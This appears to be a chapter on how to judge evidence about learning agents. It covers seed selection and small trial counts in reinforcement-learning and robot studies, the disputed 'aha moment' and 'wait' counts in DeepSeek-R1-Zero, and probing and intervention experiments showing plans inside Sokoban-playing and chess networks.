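*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries, because the same moments tend to be important for both. If both agents flee from ghosts but one spends the rest of the game going in circles, the clips won't show this difference.

The values in the formula are also the agent's own estimates. If an agent has never learned that a ghost is dangerous, it may assign nearly the same value to every action when a ghost is next to it. The importance is then close to zero, and the summary leaves out the moment that would have exposed the mistake.

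A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids filling the list with near-identical scenes by letting a new state replace only the most similar one already there. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers other criteria, including how often the agent visits a state. These choices give a more varied picture, but viewers would need to see a random sample of episodes beside the highlights to judge what is typical. An automatic summary still has an advantage over a company's video because its rule for choosing clips is public.

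### How much depends on the seed

Researchers who compare learning algorithms found the problem of selected agents in their own scores. Henderson and colleagues investigated it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Henderson's group ran one algorithm ten times with different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves seemed to come from different algorithms. Every deep reinforcement-learning paper the group reviewed, including its own, had used five seeds or fewer.

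*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found the same effect with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. It also noted that several published codebases contained routines that searched for the best seed.

There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them would pass a conventional significance test by chance. So the split-group result shows what someone could report by luck or by choice, but not how often a fair comparison goes wrong. Agarwal and colleagues came closer to measuring that in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They repeatedly sampled from 100 runs of an algorithm, drawing as many as the original publication had used (between 5 and 20), and recalculated the median score each time. Some published medians were far too high or too low, and the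 uncertainty was still substantial with 50 runs. They recommend reporting intervals and using the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which varies less than the median.

The results of a single trained agent also vary. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studied this variation in Atari agents and warned that choosing among seeds creates a multiple-comparisons problem, in which more comparisons mean more chances of a false discovery. Claims about behaviour should therefore count seeds and episodes separately. An average over both could hide the difference between ten agents that each build a ramp in 10% of episodes and a group in which one agent always builds a ramp and nine never do.

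### Robot demonstrations

The same problem affects videos of robots, which now mostly learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from reward. Trials on real robots are slow, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that researchers often run only 10 to 60 of them. A robot that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding in ten trials out of ten, so a video of ten successes can't rule out a fairly unreliable robot, even if no trials were left out.

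*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calculates that it takes about 100 real trials to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points. In one example it cites, two policies had 20 trials each and differed by 18 points, which left more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy that scored worse was actually better. The survey presents a team at the Toyota Research Institute as a model. The team runs 50 trials per task for each policy on real robots and 200 in simulation, in random order, and the evaluators don't know which policy they are testing. The team warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

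*CuraEval* (2026) tested whether a robot policy improves when it learns from a selected 75% of the demonstrations. The researchers first saved the policy at several points in training, tested each version 50 times and reported the best. Selecting demonstrations seemed to raise the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final version, 200 times, the rates were 80.5% without selection and 79.5% with it. Reporting the best version favors lucky test results, which may partly explain why the gain disappeared. It can't fully explain the change, because the rate without selection rose under the stricter procedure, and the researchers had changed several settings at once.

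Current practice is uneven. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses a separate accuracy measure to choose which version to test, runs 300 simulated episodes per task in one of its benchmarks, and calculates uncertainty by resampling the results. It also distinguishes test-episode seeds from training seeds. This matters because even a thousand episodes from one trained policy give no information about how a second training run would turn out. According to the dexterous-manipulation survey, RoboArena publishes no confidence intervals despite spanning seven institutions and thousands of trials.

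The parts of a long demonstration can also depend on one another. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, robots do one job after another without a scene reset, so an early mistake can spoil later jobs. The paper therefore advises treating the whole run as one observation, or at least accounting for the dependence between jobs. For the same reason, ten successful moments cut from one XLand episode should not be counted as ten independent pieces of evidence.

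### What a single episode can establish

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". That is right about how well an algorithm usually performs, but one episode can prove that something is possible. A single seeker riding a box proved that OpenAI's simulation allowed box surfing. Engineers can find and fix such a flaw without knowing how often agents exploit it.

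Lehman and colleagues defended the use of anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. In many of the stories, evolution exploited an unknown bug or met a goal in a way the designers had not intended. Lehman and colleagues argue that these events tend to get lost in ordinary papers, because researchers fix the bug, change the experiment and reduce the surprise to one data point. Leaving out anecdotes is therefore also selective, since it makes the systems look more predictable than the researchers found them to be. The editors also had the stories fact-checked, which is rarely done for promotional clips.

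An anecdote is weak evidence of what an agent usually does or understands, as the ape-language research showed. Summerfield and colleagues criticise that research for relying on anecdotes and for lacking a strong theory of what researchers were looking for. The lack of such a theory also makes it easy to label the agent's behaviour in XLand "experimentation", because the label ruled out hardly anything the agent might have done.

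DeepMind can restart a saved agent in the same world as often as it likes, whereas the ape researchers had only a few animals and could not replay an afternoon with Washoe. For hide-and-seek, Stooke and colleagues played every pairing of 13 saved versions of their agent in 1,000 worlds, for a total of 169,000 games. Even 1,000 runs of the ramp task, with a record of every object the agent threw or froze, would give a far better idea of whether it was building ramps on purpose or by accident.

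## The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The "aha moment" appears in a few lines of algebra that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in January 2025 with its account of R1-Zero, a language model trained to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Partway through a problem, the model stops, writes that it has had an aha moment and starts again. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning had led the model to reassess its own reasoning.

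### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to do this on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then trained it with reinforcement learning, skipping the usual step of first having the model imitate worked examples. In this training, the question and the answer so far are the observation, the next token is the action, and one complete answer is an episode.

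A standard instruction told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside labelled tags. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags properly. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a value function. If the answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

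Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits on how far the policy can move at once. According to DeepSeek's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training lasted 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million answers.

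Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct and all 16 use the tags, so the format reward cancels out. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If "wait" occurs once in two of the correct answers and once in two of the wrong ones, its advantages add up to roughly 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.3, so training makes the word more likely whether or not it helped. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training can quickly make a previously rare behavior more frequent.

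R1-Zero certainly improved. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The passage, and how the claim changed

The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

Later, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did the first time. The excerpt ends as the model suggests squaring both sides again.

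This problem does reward an insight. The equation is hard to solve for x, but it is only quadratic in a, and it factorises as

(a − x² − x − 1)(a − x² + x) = 0

Only the first factor leads to a valid solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The published lines contain the announcement of an insight, but no such change of approach and no final answer.

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* used "Aha Moment" in a section heading. DeepSeek wrote, in a passage quoted in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), that the model "learns to allocate more thinking time to a problem by reevaluating" what it has done. In the *Nature* version of September 2025, Guo and colleagues kept the excerpt but described the moment as "a sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait' during reflections", and wrote that it "clearly shows the self-evolution process" of the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model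 Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) relayed the company's view that the model had learned for itself how to check its work.

The new description is an improvement because anyone with the training records can check it by counting a word. The paper's supplementary information reports that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and the preprint attributes a jump in both answer length and performance to this change. Longer answers can contain more uses of "wait" even if the model reconsiders no more often per token. Comparing the rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after the change would show how much of the spike came from longer answers.

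DeepSeek's claim of self-evaluation includes both that reinforcement learning led R1-Zero to reconsider its reasoning and that reconsidering improves its answers. These two claims need different evidence.

### Did reinforcement learning create the habit?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the habit in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek started from. They gave it 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with R1-Zero's standard instruction. Some of its responses already contained the telltale phrases. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

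Liu and colleagues also tested five smaller base models and found self-reflection in nearly all of them. They searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false positives, and used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check the matches. They counted a question as showing self-reflection if at least one of eight responses did. This makes the behaviour look more common than it is, because if 5% of responses contain self-reflection, 34% of questions will count. The study therefore shows that the base model sometimes reconsidered, but not that it did so often. The researchers found self-reflection more often in R1-Zero.

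DeepSeek's own account now supports the explanation that the base model already had the ability. DeepSeek reports in the supplementary information that the base model had seen a large volume of written-out reasoning, and that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. As a result, the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

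Liu and colleagues also doubt that longer answers are a sign of reflection. The version of GRPO they analyse divides each answer's contribution by its length. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.00058 if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but 0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed the division, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy stayed about the same. DeepSeek's published formula for R1-Zero does not include this division, so it is unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero.

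*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of openly released models. In 18 cases, researchers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Median accuracy gains on MATH-500, a 500-question test, were 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet it wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained to imitate written-out reasoning adopted the word.

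These counts are based on a word, and a model can reconsider without using it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication by Xie and colleagues in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without any accompanying exclamation. The 18 cases also involve models with at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion.

Some of Kou and colleagues' evidence supports a larger role for reinforcement learning. The one exception among the 18 was a model that had produced "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it produced the word about 126 times as often, mostly in self-corrections. The researchers suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, but could not confirm it. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the word was almost absent after the first stage. Its frequency reached 4.0 per 1,000 tokens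 after a stage that included reasoning examples, and reinforcement learning later raised it from 4.9 to 12.4.

A small check suggests that real revisions increased as well. Experts labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 without knowing which stage they came from. By their labels, the rate of revisions rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% after it. By a language model's labels for the same sentences, the rate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, so studies that use language models as judges need human checks.

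Reinforcement learning thus probably made R1-Zero reconsider much more often, but it did not create the behaviour from nothing.

### Does reconsidering improve the answers?

Liu and colleagues tested whether self-reflection was associated with more accurate answers in R1-Zero itself. For each question on which at least one of eight answers had shown self-reflection, they sampled 100 answers and compared the accuracy of those with and without it. The reflective answers were no more accurate than the others on nearly half of the questions, but they were more accurate on the rest.

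Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but a model may also reconsider because it has made a mistake. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times. In 80 answers, it makes no mistakes and doesn't reconsider, and all 80 are correct. In the other 20, it makes a mistake and reconsiders, which corrects 10 of them. The answers with reconsideration are then 50% correct and the others 100%, even though reconsidering raised the total number of correct answers from 80 to 90.

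d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, analysed more than a million answers and came to a more negative conclusion. They trained three models with GRPO and tested them at regular intervals on MATH-500. They also tested the smallest model on 130 cryptic crossword clues and on 500 boards of Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained a "shift", in which the model abandons one strategy for another. Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all answers and did not become more frequent with training.

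For the smallest model, 2.57% of the answers with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of the others. This comparison is misleading, because about five in six of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved in any case. The separate results are more informative:

| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
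| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In mathematics, answers with a shift were worse in all three models. For the smallest model, adjusting for differences between problems shrank the gap from 18 points to about 8, so more than half of it came from shifts being more common on problems the model found hard. In crosswords, answers with a shift were better, but the difference was not significant after the same adjustment.

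These models are poor stand-ins for R1-Zero. Training raised the smallest one's math score only from 31% to 35%, so it had little opportunity to learn useful self-correction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero, but they give its shift rate as at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table. The table also lists the model's accuracy without a shift as 54%, far below the 97.3% that Guo and colleagues report on the same test.

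The study's intervention is more useful. After the smallest model had answered a mathematics problem, the researchers ran it again with an added sentence telling it to wait and reconsider. Across 320,000 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Reconsidering on request can therefore help even a model whose spontaneous shifts are associated with worse answers. But every added sentence the researchers tried asked the model to reconsider. Running the model again with a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the gain came from just having a second attempt.

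### Planted errors

The best support for self-evaluation comes from a different intervention, which Kou and colleagues ran on OLMo-3. They gave the model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
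| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The last column measures how well the word separates flawed beginnings from sound ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If training had only made the model more likely to write "wait" in general, both rates would have risen and d′ would have stayed the same. Instead, its use of the word came to depend more strongly on whether there was an error, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The experiment doesn't show that the model went on to fix the mistake, and it covers only arithmetic errors and one training run.

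There is also a theoretical reason to think "wait" helps. Over many samples, chance associations like the one in the GRPO example cancel out, and training tends to favour a word only if writing it at that point leads to reward more often than the alternatives. A lasting rise in the use of "wait" would then be evidence that the word is useful.

But the effect of training on the word depends on the details of the algorithm. After 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base model, one version of GRPO had raised the word's rate to 1.58 times its starting value, and another had lowered it to 0.81 times. Kou and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to write "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

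Other studies that Kou and colleagues cite reach different conclusions. In one, suppressing such words barely reduced the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. Another found that when models reflect after reaching an answer, they mostly confirm it. But a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues found that turning points in the text occur where the network's internal activity indicates a change in what it is about to conclude.

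### Three controls for R1-Zero

DeepSeek has released R1-Zero, so outside researchers can run the controls that its paper lacks. The first is a full comparison with the base model, using the same questions, instruction and length limit. Liu and colleagues have done part of this, but they counted by question, which does not show how often each model reconsiders.

The second is a rate over all outputs. The published excerpt is one answer from a training run that produced millions. Researchers could instead sample answers at random and record how many contain a real change of approach, how many of those changes turn a wrong line of reasoning into a correct one, and how many do the reverse.

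The third is an intervention on the reconsidering step. Researchers could stop R1-Zero just before it writes "wait", then have it generate 100 continuations as usual and 100 with "wait" and similar phrases blocked. Both sets would start from identical text, so neither the difficulty of the problem nor an earlier error could explain a difference in accuracy. The researchers would have to check that the model does not reconsider in other words. If blocking the phrases changed neither its reasoning nor its accuracy, the phrases would serve no purpose in solving the problem. If blocking stopped it from reconsidering and its accuracy fell mainly where the reasoning so far contained an error, R1-Zero would be checking its work in a way that improves its answers. Repeating the test on the base model would show whether reinforcement learning had made reconsidering more useful or only more frequent.

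## Sokoban agents: a claim of planning that was tested

R1-Zero writes out its reasoning, but most agents trained with reinforcement learning do not, so any claim that they plan must rest on their behaviour or on the activity inside their networks. Researchers have pursued such evidence furthest with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. In 2019, a DeepMind team proposed that such an agent had learned to plan. Other researchers later found something like a plan inside the network, altered it, and saw the agent take a different route.

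### A puzzle that punishes short-sighted moves

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so many mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and unless that corner is a target, the level usually becomes unsolvable.

In the version used here, each level has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Suppose one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the second box. A player who looks ahead moves the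 first box out of the way before entering.

Such levels are a fair test of foresight because the move with the quickest reward is wrong. However, solving one does not prove that the agent looks ahead, because learned values alone could lead it to the same move.

### An agent without a built-in model or search

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether an agent could learn to plan without being given a model of the game or a search procedure like AlphaGo's. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers update this memory three times before every move. Each update, called a tick, combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours and a summary of the whole board.

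Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had not seen. A large network without memory solved 96%, and I2A, an agent designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%. To test data efficiency, they trained it on just 10,000 levels. Its success rate was then 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller DRC.

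For the third sign, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC's success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler network with memory did not improve.

The first two signs are weak evidence of planning. The DRC applies the same weights at every square, so some of what it learns in one part of the board will carry over to others whether or not it plans. The benefit of waiting is stronger evidence, because a fixed set of responses to the board would not improve with time. But the DRC's memory is blank when a level begins, so the extra steps might just let it finish processing the board.

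### Thinking time and pacing

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and looked more closely at the extra steps. Standing still for six steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 points. Of all the levels tested, the extra time let it solve 6.9% that it had failed before, but also made it fail 2.2% that it had solved. In the levels that it solved only with extra time, the agent without that time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. This fits the idea that waiting helps it avoid short-sighted moves.

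The agent also delayed without being made to. It sometimes walked in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops in medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. They suggested that the agent paces because this gives the network time to develop its plan.

Three results count against the rival explanation that the loops are aimless mistakes. Making the agent stand still for six steps beforehand removed about 75% of the early loops, though this should have little effect on aimless mistakes. When the researchers replaced loops with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving.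 The smaller that penalty was, the more often standing still replaced walking in loops, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

These results are good evidence that most of the loops serve to gain time. The researchers also call the pacing "purposeful", which is a stronger claim. A habit of pacing whenever the network hasn't settled on its next moves would produce the same results, as long as it tended to increase total reward. The researchers also found little sign that the network represents whether it is pacing.

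### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the agent. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that a DRC might store two facts about each square: the direction, if any, in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it.

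To check, they trained linear probes, which are simple programs that try to read such facts from a network's activity. For each possible answer k, a probe calculates a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, and wₖ is a list of 32 weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

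The probes predicted the agent's future steps well. In the last layer, their F1 scores for the four directions were between 0.80 and 0.84. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses.) Baseline probes, given only the contents of the square, scored between 0 and 0.23. This baseline is weak because one square contains no information about the rest of the board. But when the researchers gave both kinds of probe a 3-by-3 patch, the baseline still reached only about 0.35, compared with 0.87 for probes of the network's activity. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

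This kind of decoding cannot show that the agent plans. Sokoban involves no chance, and the trained agent always takes the action it scores highest, so the board and the network determine every later move. Even if the agent merely reacted to each position, someone with enough computing power could predict its whole route from the starting position. A probe with so few weights can't work out a route by itself, so the network has probably already calculated something about the future. But it might not use that information to choose its moves. Testing whether it does requires changing the supposed plan while leaving the board unchanged.

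### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. It normally took the short one. To change what the network represented about a square, they added a probe's weights to the activity there:

g′ = g + wₖ

This invented example uses two numbers per square instead of 32. Let g be (1, 2), and let the weights be (2, −1) for "down" and (0, 1) for "never". "Down" scores 0 and "never" scores 2, so the probe predicts that the agent will never step onto the square. Adding the weights for "down" changes g to (3, 1). "Down" now scores 5 and "never" scores 1, so the probe predicts that the agent will step onto the square by moving down.

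In one of the paper's examples, the researchers added "never" to squares along the short path and "down" to the first square of the long path. The plan decoded after four steps followed the short path without these changes and the long path with them. The researchers had specified a direction for only one square of the long path, so the network must have supplied the rest. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent completed the level by the long path.

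They did the same with boxes that had a short and a long route to a target. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type (25 designs, each in eight orientations). As a control, the researchers added random weights of similar overall size.

| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
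| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets of random weights. Apparently, disturbing the squares on the short path is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The probe weights worked much better, especially in the last layer, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

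When the researchers stopped adding "never" to the short route, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Part of the effect on the agent's path therefore came from blocking the short route. This objection applies less to the box results.

Another 200 levels used the blocked-corridor problem. The agent solved none of them without extra time and the vast majority with it. Bush and colleagues then tried adding the missing part of the plan, a step into the corridor, instead of giving the agent extra time. Adding the step in some layers let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Changing the internal plan can therefore improve the agent's play as well as make it take a detour.

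The decoded plans also suggest what happens while the agent waits. At first, the plan was to push the nearest box straight onto the target at the corridor's mouth. Over the next few steps, a path grew backwards from the box at the far end, and when it reached the mouth, the plan changed. The agent needed more extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridors were longer, with none for length 2, one for length 4, two for length 10 and three for length 14. Any network that passes information between neighbouring squares might be slower over longer distances, so the timing alone doesn't establish planning. But the timing and the decoded paths together make it unlikely that the agent was only using the extra steps to finish taking in the board's layout.

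### A stricter test on harder levels

Hand-built levels with two clear routes make it easy to see whether an intervention works, but they are unlike most Sokoban puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues ran 24,000 tests on difficult standard levels. They changed the agent's internal activity just enough to raise the chosen answer's score to a set level, then checked whether the agent acted accordingly.

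| What the probe predicts | F1 | Agent followed the change | Followed at least one of three alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's steps | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets a box next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The third row shows why decoding isn't enough to show that an agent uses the information. The probe could predict fairly well which box the agent would move next, but changing the activity the probe read hardly affected the agent's choice. Only the box directions had a strong influence.

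Taufeeque and colleagues added the last column because the network seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. Such resistance would suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but these figures don't demonstrate resistance. If each attempt succeeds 49.3% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed in about 87% of cases (1 − 0.507³), slightly more than the reported 82.5%. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other rows, almost exactly the reported values. Comparing the success rates for harmless and harmful pushes would be a better test.

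The two studies' results seem to conflict on the agent's own steps, which Bush and colleagues redirected in over 90% of levels and Taufeeque and colleagues in 7% of cases. The difference in levels probably explains much of this. In a hard puzzle, the planned pushes largely determine where the agent has to walk, so changing one step conflicts with the rest of the plan. In a simple level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could also choose the agent's path. In a nearly empty level, they directed a box for four steps and then stopped interfering. The agent abandoned the imposed route for a simpler one, which it would not have done if the intervention had just started a fixed sequence of moves.

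### How the plan may grow

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, describes a mechanism. Each layer of the network keeps several numbers, called channels, for every square. The researchers found that many channels directly represent the network's tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or much later. They call these path channels.

The network's kernels, the learned weights that combine neighbouring squares, then extend the paths. If the channel for "right" is active at a box's square, a kernel can activate the same channel one square further on, and the next tick can extend the path again. According to the paper, the network can backtrack, and paths grow from both boxes and targets, as Bush and colleagues also saw in the plans they decoded. The paper's account also makes the claim easier to check, because it identifies specific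 weights that other researchers can alter.

### A plan, but perhaps no search

Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition. Many traditional definitions require an agent to consult an explicit model of its environment, which the DRC does not have. Guez and colleagues questioned whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent somehow predict the consequences of its actions.

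Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They conclude that the DRC has a plan that affects its behaviour and, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. They found no separate value estimates for competing plans. The thinking time a level needed also had little relation to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

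Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search that starts from the boxes and the targets at once. The disagreement is mainly about whether the network evaluates its plans, and their evidence for this is less systematic. It includes episodes in which the network seems to drop an impossible route for a longer one, or to reassign boxes to different targets. They compare these revisions to the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1. But they chose these examples from levels designed to make the plans easy to see. Researchers could take random levels and compare how often the network replaces routes that cannot work with how often it replaces routes that can. If it discards both kinds equally often, it may be revising its plans without judging them.

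### Larger puzzles and other networks

The agent's ability to plan also has limits that a person's would not. The DRC's final layers accept only boards of the size used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a simple program that reads the next move from the rest of the network. The modified agent solved some much larger puzzles, but only 64 of the 484 whose height and width both exceeded the training size. It also solved only 221 of the 486 puzzles that fit within the training size, so unfamiliar designs, the replacement program or both must account for some of the failures.

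A simpler test used long but straightforward zigzag corridors. The agent solved every one up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it waited. A procedure that could extend a path indefinitely should have succeeded with enough time. Even at the normal size, the agent occasionally fails oddly. In one level, it kept pushing a box onto a target, removing it and putting another box on the same target.

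The detailed results come from very few agents. Bush and colleagues repeated their main interventions with five sets of probes, but on only one trained agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans in an agent they trained separately, which supports the finding, though the two teams shared a member.

Both teams also found a decodable plan in a ResNet, a type of network that keeps no memory between moves. A ResNet can't benefit from standing still, so the test with extra steps would not have revealed its plan. Bush and colleagues have only preliminary results for Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts. They found little evidence that a DRC represented its route for the whole episode, but they could decode which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps.

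They also outline how their method could be applied to Breakout. Researchers would first try to decode which bricks the agent will remove over the next ten hits, then check whether these predictions develop into a planned hole through the wall. Finally, they would alter the predictions to make the agent dig somewhere else. If the tunnel moved as intended, that would show that something in the network controls where it goes, which a saliency map does not show.

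### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-known comparable evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. They selected tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves, and found that the network represents future moves in the correct solution. They then altered its activity at individual squares, and changes at the squares where later moves would end had unusually large effects on its choice of next move.

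The study examined one line of play at a time, so it did not test whether the network compares alternatives. It also used puzzles chosen to favour look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several possible sequences and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies considerably with the position.

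A network can look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests by Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails there or is overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's preferences for certain moves, override the look-ahead.

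## Controls that separate foresight from learned habit

Researchers tested the Sokoban agents' plans by changing the activity inside their networks. Psychologists can't change a crow's plan this way, so they create situations in which an animal that looks ahead will behave differently from one that repeats what worked before. These tests require only observing behaviour, so they also work on agents whose networks nobody can yet interpret.

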